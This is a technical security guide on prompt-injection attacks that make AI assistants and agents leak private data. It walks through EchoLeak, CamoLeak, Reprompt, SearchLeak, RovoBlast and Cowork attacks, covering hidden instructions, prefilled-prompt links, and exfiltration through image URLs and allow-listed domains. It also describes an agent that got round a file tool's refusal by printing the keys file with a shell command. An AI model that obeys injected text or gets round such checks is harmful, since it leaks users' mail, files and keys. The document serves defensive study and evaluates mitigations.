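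Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates the restriction to 8 September, seventeen days before Noma went public. The leak Noma described was its own demonstration.

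An attacker can also misuse an allowed domain without owning it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, whose CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms runs on the same domain and accepts answers through the URL. PromptArmor created a form and sent the test user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant's response included an image URL containing text from other emails as a form answer. The browser submitted that answer when it tried to load the image, even though no image existed. The user never opened the malicious email, and a single response leaked parts of more than 40 others.

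PromptArmor reported this on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday, deployed its first fix on Tuesday and patched further products by 18 December. PromptArmor reported more problems in January, which Superhuman also fixed, and the findings became public on 12 January 2026. PromptArmor describes tests, not attacks on real users. Superhuman Go, a related product, had loaded an image directly from the attacker's domain, so an attack there did not need Google Forms.

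A CSP entry can include a path as well as a domain. A developer who needs one folder of images on a shared domain can allow only that folder, which may block other services on the domain, such as forms.

### Loading images through a proxy

An image proxy is a server that fetches remote images for the user. The chat software rewrites each image address so that the browser contacts the proxy, and the CSP can then block every other source. The site hosting the image receives the proxy's network address instead of the user's, and it cannot set cookies in the user's browser.

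Loading images through a proxy protects the user's network address but not the data in the link. The proxy requests the full URL from the attacker's server, whose log then shows the proxy's network address and any password that the model put in the query string. Scanning the returned image does not help, because the request has already delivered the password.

To stop the leak, the proxy has to reject suspicious addresses before contacting them. GitHub's proxy, Camo, uses signatures, codes that only GitHub can compute. When someone includes an external image in a Markdown file, GitHub replaces the image's address with a signed Camo address. SecurityWeek explains that Camo fetches an image only if GitHub signed its address. A model cannot add a password to a signed address without invalidating the signature. This defense works only if GitHub never signs addresses that the model has just written.

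In June 2025 a researcher at the security vendor Legit Security found a way to leak data from GitHub Copilot Chat using only valid signatures. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* describes how an attacker could prepare Camo addresses, one for each character, and then inject instructions for Copilot to spell out a secret by displaying the matching images. No single address contained the secret, but the attacker could read it from the sequence of requests. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that this exposed source code and secrets from private repositories. GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by disabling images in Copilot Chat completely.

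The attack resembles Rehberger's test on ChatGPT, but with a full alphabet. If an attacker has *n* addresses that pass the check, each request can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits of information, and *k* requests can reveal

*k* × log₂ *n* bits.

Each request could carry about 3.2 bits with Rehberger's nine addresses, or 6 bits with 64 addresses. An access key of 40 random characters from a 64-character alphabet contains 240 bits, so stealing it with 64 addresses would take 40 requests. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images per response. A limit of five would force the attacker to spread this theft over eight responses, making it slower and easier to notice but not preventing it.

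Reddy and Gujral count a signed proxy among the defences that would stop a zero-click leak, but they ran no experiments, and CamoLeak is a counterexample. A safer proxy would download each picture when it signs the address and serve only that stored copy. The attacker would learn nothing from the order in which a user's browser loads the pictures. The vendor would have to pay for the storage, and some pictures would be out of date.

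A proxy may also let an attacker reach computers inside the vendor's network. Reddy and Gujral recommend that proxies refuse private network addresses and long chains of redirects, and limit the size and duration of each download.

### Removing links from the answer

The display software can also delete external links and images from an answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails, files and chats, had this safeguard as well as a filter for injected instructions and a CSP. An attack called EchoLeak defeated all three. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, then the research team of the vendor Aim Security, explains the chain in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025):

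1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections on common topics such as leave and onboarding, and repeats the same instructions in each. Copilot searches for passages relevant to the employee's question, so covering many topics makes it more likely to retrieve the email.
2. The instructions appear to address a human reader and never mention AI. Microsoft's filter lets them through.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these topics. The model follows the instructions, picks the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into an image address.
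4. Copilot's software removes external links and images written in the usual Markdown style, with the address in parentheses. It misses Markdown's reference style, which puts the address on a separate line.
5. The CSP blocks the attacker's domain but allows every subdomain of `teams.microsoft.com`. One Microsoft Teams service there fetches any address that a request names, so the image points to this service, with the attacker's address inside.
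6. The browser contacts Teams, and Microsoft's server contacts the attacker.

The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. Aim Labs had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The route through Teams did not require this step.

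Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning that it sends the browser on to another site, but Ravia describes a request made by Microsoft's server. The difference matters because a browser also applies the CSP to redirects, so it would have blocked a redirect to the attacker's domain, but it cannot control a request that a server makes.

A stricter CSP would have stopped the automatic request but left the reference-style link, which could still leak the data if the employee clicked it. Removing links of every style would have stopped both. Improving the filter for injected instructions seems less promising, since Ravia's email read like an ordinary message to a colleague.

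Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain how Microsoft determined this, though it probably had records to check because its servers made the outgoing requests. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use, not because criminals used it.

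Step 4 failed because the software looked for particular ways of writing a link. It is more reliable to convert the Markdown to HTML first and then check every link and image, since all the Markdown styles produce the same HTML elements. The software must also finish checking each element before displaying it, which is awkward when an answer appears a few words at a time. In 2025, Omer Mayraz found that this gradual display could let dangerous HTML past a filter in GitLab Duo, GitLab's coding assistant.

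GitLab responded to his report by restricting links and images to trusted domains. The new function's name, which Willison gives as `isRelativeUrlWithoutEmbeddedUrls`, suggests that it also rejects an address containing another address. Such a rule would have rejected the Teams address in EchoLeak.

Removing every external link also removes the citations users need to check an answer. A product that searches the web could instead keep links that exactly match a search result and remove any that the model has altered, because an altered address may contain private data.

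### Previews and messages outside the chat window

People also read an agent's answers in Slack, Telegram and Outlook, where the chat window's CSP has no effect. When a messaging app makes a link preview, its server usually requests the page. Like an ordinary image proxy, that server hides the user's network address but still passes on any data in the link.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through such apps, leaked data through link previews in its default Telegram configuration. It says users can stop the leak by setting `linkPreview` to false in OpenClaw's settings. It does not report that the default has changed or that anyone has exploited the leak. Slack has similar settings for individual messages. According to Willison (2024), Rehberger noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a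 developer can set both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false when an app posts a message.

Turning off previews removes the titles and thumbnails that help users recognise a page. It also protects only the original message. Another app may create its own preview if a user copies the link there, and clicking the link still sends the data. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to let people set previews for each chat or channel, so that they could turn them off for agents and keep them for friends. Previews can also feed hostile text to an assistant, which the next section covers.

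Some agents write messages themselves and can put images in them. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack on Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before sending an email or a Teams message, but PromptArmor found it did not ask when the recipient was the user.

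In the test, the user had uploaded a skill (a file of instructions for a type of task) in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent files and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. Anyone who has these links can download the files without a password. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images from the attacker's server and so sent it the links.

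The attack succeeded in all five trials, including with Claude Opus 4.7, then among the most advanced models. Five trials of one injection cannot establish a general success rate, but they show that the attack did not depend on a lucky run. The user could not easily have noticed it because Cowork's activity log never displayed the message's contents. PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk of the product's design and reported no fix or real-world attacks.

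PromptArmor advises administrators to block file downloads from SharePoint, which stops Cowork from getting the links. Users could then view the affected files only in a browser and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft could cause less disruption by removing external images from messages the agent writes. Requiring approval would help only if the user could see the image addresses, and it would not suit scheduled tasks, which run while the user is away.

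### Reviewing a sample policy

CSP lists tend to grow. Bing Chat's 2023 policy had four known image domains, whereas the Microsoft 365 Copilot policy that Ravia published had 29 different entries, of which 11 were wildcards and 14 appeared twice. A reviewer should check who can write to each domain, who can read its logs and when its registration expires.

Here is a policy for an imaginary assistant, combining its own domains with some of the entries that caused trouble above:

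```
default-src 'self';
connect-src 'self';
img-src 'self'
        https://images.assistant.example
        https://docs.google.com
        https://*.sharepoint.com
        https://*.teams.microsoft.com
        https://*.partner-cms.example
```

The word `'self'` stands for the site that served the page. "Logs" here includes any record of a request, such as the answers to a form. The details about the `.example` domains are invented for the exercise.

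| Image source | Who can write to it? | Who can read its logs? | When does its registration end? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'self'` | The vendor's staff | The vendor's staff | In two years, with automatic renewal | Keep |
| `images.assistant.example` | The vendor's staff | The vendor and its hosting company | In two years, with automatic renewal | Keep |
| `docs.google.com` | Anyone with a Google account | Google; a form's owner can read its answers | Google controls renewal | Remove |
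| `*.sharepoint.com` | Any SharePoint customer | Microsoft, and possibly a server the attacker chooses | Microsoft controls renewal | Replace with the company's own site |
| `*.teams.microsoft.com` | Microsoft, as far as the reviewer knows | Microsoft | Microsoft controls renewal | Investigate |
| `*.partner-cms.example` | A former partner | The former partner | In five weeks, without automatic renewal | Remove |

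The Teams entry made EchoLeak a zero-click attack, even though it looks safe on all three questions. The reviewer therefore also needs to ask whether any service on the domain can fetch another address. If one can, whoever runs the server at that address can read the request. A wildcard makes this hard to check because it covers every service on every subdomain, including ones Microsoft adds later. The reviewer should remove the Teams entry unless the assistant needs a particular image server there, in which case the entry should name only that server.

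The company's own SharePoint site needs the same check, even if naming it instead of using the wildcard blocks attackers' sites, because it may also have a service that fetches outside addresses.

Registration dates need regular checks, since an entry that is safe today may expire next month. The former partner's domain should come off the list now, while the partner still owns it, because a stranger could register it once it expires, as Noma did with Salesforce's. Some entries can change hands even if the main domain never expires, because cloud companies often give each customer a name on a shared domain, and another customer may be able to claim that name after the first one gives it up.

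The revised policy allows images from the vendor's two sources and the company's SharePoint site. If users still want pictures from Google documents, the vendor can copy them to `images.assistant.example` when a user connects the document. The vendor should not fetch them on demand from an address in the model's answer, because that request could leak the data before the browser applied the policy.

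## Handling links and documents that users supply

Users give an assistant a lot of text that other people wrote, by pasting links, uploading files and clicking links that open the assistant. A user's decision to share this material doesn't make it safe. Someone who asks for a summary of a page usually didn't write it, may not know who did, and wants the summary because she hasn't read it.

### What the user can and cannot vouch for

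PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack through an uploaded file. Rovo is the AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira for tracking work and Confluence for shared documents. The test user uploaded a "Backlog Guide", the sort of file people find online, and asked Rovo to organise his Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide made Rovo add the contents of tickets and Confluence documents to an address on the attacker's site and open that address. The finished chat showed suggested ticket changes but no sign of the theft.

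The attack worked even after the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting did not remove Rovo's tool for opening search results. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026 and reported that Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August.

*Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, a post on Atlassian's community site, gives the short answer as no, on the grounds that Rovo filters and scans files and checks permissions before the model generates anything. PromptArmor's test is a counterexample. Permission checks couldn't have helped, because Rovo read only what the user was allowed to read.

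Atlassian compares such attacks to phishing. In a statement in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, it advises customers to verify that anything they give its apps comes from a trusted source. This advice is reasonable for a file from an unknown website, but users can't inspect hidden text, and a trusted site may contain text written by strangers.

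Willison describes a test that the browser maker Brave ran on Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose assistant can act on sites where the user is logged in. When the user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, instructions in one of the posts could make Comet find the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery and take the resulting code from Gmail. Brave later reported that Perplexity's first fixes had failed.

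Text on a web page can also be written to look like a request from the user. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a page containing a passage between markers that labelled it an explicit user request. The passage said that the user had picked the wrong page, directed the assistant to another one and authorised it to share personal information there. Instructions on the second page then led the agent to open Gmail and submit the emails to the attacker's address. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before Comet's launch. The browser had fetched the passage from a website, so it had the information to identify it as web content regardless of the markers.

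### Text that only the model reads

According to United Nations University, attackers can hide instructions in white text on a white background, HTML comments, style rules, and image metadata, or split an instruction into fragments across a page that form it only when combined. These methods work because the software often gives the model the page's text without its appearance, so the model can read tiny or invisible text as easily as a headline.

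In *CoSnitch* (2026), the security vendor Varonis tested the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot by publishing a page with a hidden instruction and asking Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but also wrote the attacker's text into its persistent memory, the notes it reads back in later conversations.

Deleting invisible HTML doesn't remove text hidden in images. Comet lets users paste in screenshots, and Willison describes a Brave test in which the model could follow instructions in an image that were too faint for people to notice.

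Besides a title and description, a page's metadata may include Open Graph tags, which supply the text and picture for link previews. Browsers display only the title, but an assistant that fetches a preview may put all the metadata into the context window, even if the user mentioned the link without asking for a summary.

A server can also send AI visitors a different page. Each request includes a network address and usually a line naming the software that made it, so a site that recognises an assistant can send the hostile version only to it. A user who opens the link to check it then sees nothing wrong, and a security scanner that fetches its own copy may also miss the attack. The scanner needs to examine the same copy the model will read, and the vendor should keep that copy for later investigation. Unit 42 found phishing pages that did the reverse, looking harmless to automated visitors.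 Lan and colleagues warn of pages that look credible to people and carry instructions for agents in their metadata, but do not estimate how common such pages are.

### Silent Egress in detail

The eBay experiment by Lan and colleagues, which ran a 7-billion-parameter model with the secrets already in its context, does measure how well such metadata works once an agent has read it. The software copied up to 500 characters of each part of the page into the context without cleaning them. The test varied three things:

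1. The injected text was in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link.
2. The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of up to three redirects.
3. The text asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces.

That makes 16 combinations, and Lan and colleagues ran each 30 times, for 480 runs. A server playing the attacker's part recorded the requests it received. The first measure is the share of runs in which at least one request arrived:

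P(egress) = runs with a request to the attacker's server ÷ all runs

Requests arrived in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 120 further runs on harmless pages there were none, so the model wasn't contacting the server by accident. Redirects made almost no difference. Combining direct and redirected runs gives 60 runs for each figure below:

| Place of the injected text | P(egress), one request | P(egress), four pieces |
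|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 86.7% |
| Body | 100% | 80.0% |
| Link text | 100% | 76.7% |
| Description | 96.7% | 65.0% |

Even the description, the least effective place, worked nearly every time with a single request. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, probably because the model had to keep count of the pieces over several requests. The answer on screen showed no sign of the attack in 95% of the successful cases.

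A second measure concerns what the requests contained:

Leak@*k* = runs with sensitive data in at least one of the first *k* requests ÷ all runs

For split secrets, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. Under its own definition, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because the first request is one of the first three. The Leak@1 figure matches the average of the detailed results, so the error must be in Leak@3 or its definition. The reported 84% fall in Leak@3 should be disregarded.

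Even the 73% fall in Leak@1 is hard to interpret. A single fragment is supposed to count as sensitive data, and 77% of the runs with split secrets sent the attacker something, so either many first requests contained no real fragment or the detector failed to recognise four-character pieces. Lan and colleagues also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece arrives, but do not report its value, so how often an attacker could have reassembled the secret is unknown.

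Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately favourable to the attacker, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple wording. The favourable set-up raises the rate and the simple wording lowers it, so 88.1% is neither a lower nor an upper bound for other systems. They suspect that more capable models would be at greater risk because such models use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. However, the newer agents that Ye and colleagues tested mostly ignored plain injected commands.

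### Which defences stopped the leak

Lan and colleagues then tried eight defences against one version of the attack, with the text in the page's body, no redirects and the secret in one request. They ran the attack 30 times with each defence and 30 times without any.

| Defence | Runs in which the model attempted a request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt saying never to follow web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
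| Delimiters marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "secret" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

Delimiters alone had no effect on this model. The system prompt helped somewhat, but with 30 runs the true leak rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Adding delimiters to the system prompt changed the result by three runs, which could easily be chance.

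The allow-list gives the clearest result. In every run, the model tried to send the secret and the software blocked it because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. This follows almost directly from how an allow-list works. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can receive data through a permitted domain would get past the list.

We can conclude less from the other filters because they block strings that the paper's own examples contain. The filter for suspicious addresses, which Lan and colleagues call redirect detection, blocks any path containing "collect", and the attack's requests went to `/collect`, which an attacker could have renamed. The word filter blocks "secret" and "api_key", and the example key in the paper is `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`.

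The filter for random-looking values uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the characters in a string are. For a string in which character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the total,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The filter blocks values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character. The example key has an entropy of about 3.85, so it would have passed. No string of 16 characters or fewer can exceed 4 bits, because log₂ 16 = 4. If a secret were sent in four-character pieces, each piece would be too short for the filter to examine.

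The attempt rates are also odd, because these filters check a request after the model has made it and so shouldn't affect whether it tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active, but don't explain how information about the monitoring would reach the model. The software may have supplied it, or the attempts may have been miscounted. Either way, the entropy filter blocked nothing in this test, so its 0% result can't be credited to the filter's rule.

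### Links that write the user's prompt

A prefilled-prompt link puts hostile text in the user's own message, whereas the attacks described so far put it in other content the assistant reads. Many assistants accept a prompt in the URL, so `https://assistant.example/?q=weekend+in+Rome` opens the chat with "weekend in Rome" already in the message box. This is useful for bookmarks and buttons on other sites. Some assistants have also run the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

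An attacker can write such a prompt and send the link by email or chat. The link leads to the assistant's real domain, so it passes a check for official domains, and the browser opens it in the user's logged-in session. The model receives the text as a user message, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from everyone else's would follow it. The vendor has to fix this in the software that turns addresses into messages.

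The first of four well-documented cases, CometJacking, affected Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. LayerX, a browser security vendor, found that an unrecognised value in a link's `collection` parameter made the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. The link also contained instructions to gather emails and calendar entries, encode them in base64 and send them out with a short Python program. The encoding evaded Perplexity's safeguard against sending sensitive data directly.

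Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Copilot removed private data from a URL before fetching it, but only on the first request. The researchers' prompt told Copilot to make every request twice, and the second one included the private data. The attacker's server then answered each request with a new instruction, first to send the user's location, then what Copilot knew about the user, then a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued even after the user closed the tab. Since most of the instructions came later from the server, nobody could tell from the link what the attacker would take.

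In January 2026 Varonis reported that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. By June Varonis had found a different attack on that product through the same `q` parameter. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the prompt made Copilot search the user's mail and write the title of a message into an image address. Microsoft's software neutralised HTML in finished answers, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still arriving. The page's Content Security Policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search, running on Microsoft's servers, fetched the attacker's address, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

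Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how a link could pass a prompt to Atlassian's Rovo through the `rovoChatPrompt` parameter. An attacker didn't need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian filled in the user's default one if the link left it blank. Rovo ran the prompt without warning the user, asking for confirmation or showing that the text came from a link.

| | CometJacking | Reprompt | SearchLeak | RovoBlast |
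|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Perplexity Comet | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Atlassian Rovo |
| Entry point | Prompt in the address, with `collection` | `q` | `q` | `rovoChatPrompt` |
| Data reached | Assistant's memory, Gmail, Calendar | Name, location, past conversations | Mail, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Confluence, Jira, SharePoint, Outlook |
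| Exit route | Python code posting encoded data | Repeated fetches from the attacker's server | Image request passed on by Bing | Rovo's own request to the attacker's server |
| Fix | Perplexity first rejected the report; later fix reported second-hand | Microsoft patched it by publication | Microsoft fixed it on its servers (CVE-2026-42824) | Atlassian fixed it on its servers on 8 July 2026 |

The record for CometJacking is the weakest. LayerX reported it on 27 August 2025, and Perplexity marked the report "Not Applicable" because it could not identify any security impact. According to the marketing site Valasys Media, Perplexity later told *TIME* that the report had been vague, and that the company had since deployed a fix and found no evidence of exploitation. LayerX does not mention a fix in its account.

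The two accounts of RovoBlast from the discoverers' side differ on how the data got out. Varonis says it left through ResearchAgent, a Rovo tool that browses the web by itself. In loacker's original bug report, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, Rovo fetches a supposed image from an address containing the data. Both could be true if ResearchAgent fetched that address. Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid $6,000 for it in January and didn't deploy the fix until July. The fix stopped links from running prompts automatically, but it didn't close the route through uploaded files, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

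These attacks enter in nearly the same way but use different routes to get data out. SearchLeak needed three flaws, and repairing any one of them would have broken that attack, but an attacker with another way to get data out could have used the same parameter. It makes more sense to stop the parameter's text from running than to block each route out.

Safeguards that stop links from running prompts automatically still need testing. In *CoSnitch*, Varonis returned to the consumer version of Copilot, where the `q` parameter alone now only filled in the prompt box. Adding an undocumented second parameter still ran the prompt immediately. The researchers learned of it by asking Copilot why prompts couldn't run automatically. Its explanations included the parameter's name and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released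 patches on 18 August 2026.

These were researchers' demonstrations. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch in an attack, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports the same for SearchLeak.

### An intake procedure

A vendor can apply the same procedure to anything a user supplies:

1. Show any prefilled text and wait for the user to send it.
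2. Fetch the page or open the file in isolation from the user's accounts.
3. Drop metadata and hidden text that the task doesn't need.
4. Attach a provenance label to what remains.
5. Withhold private data and tools while the model reads it.

Waiting for the user to submit a prompt that came from a link requires one extra key press. The chat window should show the whole prompt, including any text below the edge of the box, and label it as coming from a link. The server must enforce the wait for every parameter it accepts, documented or not.

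Confirmation does not protect a user who approves a misleading prompt. In both Reprompt and the Rovo bug report, the prompt was a request for help identifying a bird in a picture, which a person in a hurry might well have sent. The software should keep a record that the text came from a link, even after the user presses Enter, and start the conversation without access to the user's mailbox. If the task requires mail, the assistant can ask for access and specify what it needs to read.

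Isolation in the second step means that the fetching program has none of the user's cookies or saved logins and cannot reach the company's internal network. A hostile page then can't use the fetch itself to act in the user's name, but the assistant also can't open pages behind a login. For those pages, the user can upload a copy, or the vendor can use a connection limited to reading that one site. The fetcher should record every redirect and save the final page.

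What to drop in the third step depends on the request. A summary of an article rarely needs the description, the Open Graph tags or the HTML comments, but someone who asks what reviewers thought of a draft needs the comments in the file. Hidden text can also be legitimate, such as picture descriptions for blind readers. Cleaning reduces the number of places where an attacker can hide text, but it can't make a page safe. In the eBay experiment, attacks that put a single request for the secret in the body of the page succeeded every time.

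The fourth step preserves what the software knows about the text's origin. For the page comparing conference hotels in the earlier example, the label might read:

```
supplied by:       user, pasted into the chat
address given:     https://hotels.example/compare
address reached:   https://hotels.example/en/compare
fetched:           7 October 2026, 09:14 UTC
possible authors:  site owner, advertisers, guests who post reviews
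kept:              title, visible text
removed:           description, comments, hidden elements
```

The label is a record for the software to use rather than another warning to the model. In Lan and colleagues' test, wrapping the page in tags that marked it as untrusted made no difference.

Lan and colleagues propose using labels for taint tracking, a technique from conventional software security. The system marks text from a web page as tainted, and anything the text influences inherits the mark. If a tainted value is about to enter a network request or a file path, the system can block it, ask the user or log it. The mark would identify even a four-character piece of a password, which a filter could miss. Lan and colleagues did not build or test this system, and influence is hard to trace inside a language model because anything the model writes after reading a page may depend on that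 page. A cautious system would have to mark everything the model writes after that point, and users would soon face more requests for approval than they could judge.

The fifth step avoids much of that difficulty. If the model reads the hotel page without the user's mail in its context and without any tool that can send a request, a hidden instruction cannot make it leak the mail. The instruction can still distort the summary, and the summary may carry it into a later step, a problem that isolation designs try to solve.

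Some tasks require both the reference and the private data. The Rovo user wanted his tickets organised according to the guide, so Rovo had to read both. Rovo could first read the guide alone and turn it into a short list of sorting rules. Once the user had approved the rules, Rovo could apply them to the tickets without the guide in its context and without the ability to open web addresses.

Customers can limit some of an assistant's access themselves. Varonis says Rovo can't be completely uninstalled, and advises organisations to disconnect systems Rovo doesn't need, keep legal, HR and finance data out of its reach, and turn off browsing agents they don't use. Administrators should then check which tools the assistant can still call, because in PromptArmor's test the data left through a tool that was still available after the organisation had turned off web search.

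## Deciding which addresses an agent may fetch

An assistant that summarises a single page can do so without access to the user's mail, but a research agent may have to open dozens of pages while it has private data in its context. The agent sends its requests from the vendor's servers or from a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run code. A browser's Content Security Policy has no effect there, so other software has to check each address and decide whether to allow the request. This check is called an egress control. In the eBay experiment, a simple egress control stopped every leak, even though the model tried to leak data in every run.

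Three rules are in use for deciding which addresses an agent may fetch. A domain allow-list permits addresses on named sites. Anthropic's rule permits addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. OpenAI's rule permits addresses that an independent web crawler has already found.

### What each rule checks

With a domain allow-list, the software compares the domain in the address with the list and usually ignores the rest. It can refuse an unlisted address or ask the user to approve it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) calls such lists the primary defence for agents that run in sandboxes. The list guarantees only that the request goes to an approved domain. The path and query can still contain anything, including a password. The list also leaves out every good site that nobody thought to add, which is a much bigger problem for an agent that compares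 hotels than for one that uses four company services.

Small details change what a list permits. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes domain filters in which an entry for `shop.example` also covers all its subdomains, and an entry can include a path. Anthropic also warns about lookalike letters, since a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but makes a different domain.

Anthropic's own rule concerns where an address came from. It applies to `web_fetch`, the tool with which Claude reads a page. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* as it stood in June 2026, Claude may fetch an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

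- a message from the user;
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs;
- the result of an earlier search or fetch.

If a hidden instruction tells Claude to add a password to an attacker's address, the tool refuses the resulting address because it is new. Anthropic also excludes addresses that come from Claude's code-running tools, presumably because Claude could otherwise use a program to assemble one. The rule wrongly blocks addresses that Claude remembers correctly from training or could easily work out, such as the second page of a list, but the user can get past it by pasting the address into the chat. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters.

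Under a rule OpenAI published in January 2026, ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the identical address is in an index built by a crawler with no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. An address that was already public is much less likely to contain that user's secrets. The rule needs no list of trusted sites, so a small blog passes if the crawler has visited it. The rule is likely to stop pages that are too new for the index, pages that block crawlers, and shared documents whose address only a few people know. When an address isn't in the index, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed in that chat.

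The table applies the rules to an agent that compares conference hotels. Its allow-list contains `hotels.example` and `docs.google.com`.

| Address | Domain allow-list | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page on `hotels.example` that the user pasted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The next page of that site, worked out by the model | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed if indexed |
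| A news article from an hour ago, found by search | Blocked | Allowed | Probably unverified |
| An attacker's address with private data added | Blocked | Blocked | Unverified |
| A Google form with private data in the address | Allowed | Blocked | Unverified |
| One of 36 attacker's pages listed in an email | Blocked | Allowed if a developer's tool read the email | Allowed if indexed |

The allow-list lets the agent leak data through the Google form. The two exact-address rules stop that, but the agent can still leak data through its choice of which of the attacker's 36 pages to fetch. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of leak in products.

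### Approved sites that accept or record data

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files and runs code in a sandbox that blocks almost all domains. One exception was Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, describes an attack through this exception:

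1. The user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that poses as a skill. The document contains instructions in white, one-point type.
2. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files. The hidden instructions tell it to upload the largest one to Anthropic's API, using an account key that belongs to the attacker.
3. The sandbox lets the request through because the domain is on the list, and the file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account.

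Cowork required no approval during the attack. PromptArmor ran it on Claude Haiku, a small model, and in another test got the larger Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route. PromptArmor gives no success rates for either.

Rehberger had already found the upload route in Claude's chat app, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but had not fixed the flaw. There is little evidence of a later fix, though a blog post, Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, mentions a partial patch in mid-February 2026. The attack depended on the attacker's account key, so a narrow fix would be to let the sandbox contact the API only with the user's own key.

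PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the default list of allowed addresses in Google's coding tool Antigravity included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. In the test, which Willison also describes, a web page with instructions in one-pixel type got the agent to collect code and cloud access keys and send them there. Antigravity's file tools refused to open the file containing the keys, so the agent printed its contents with a shell command. Removing `webhook.site` from the list would close this route, but PromptArmor found three more that did not need the browser tools. Willison suggests giving coding agents access only to keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does less damage.

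An approved site can leak data even if the attacker cannot read its logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need no approval to fetch any page on `huggingface.co`, a site where people publish models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts a request for certain files as a download. An attacker could publish several repositories, have the agent encode data by fetching files from some of them, and read the data from the download counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

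Anyone reviewing an allow-list should check whether each site lets strangers upload content, read a record of visits, or see a counter that changes when someone visits. Large sites with many services often allow at least one of these, and they are the sites users most want on the list.

### Applying the rule to every tool

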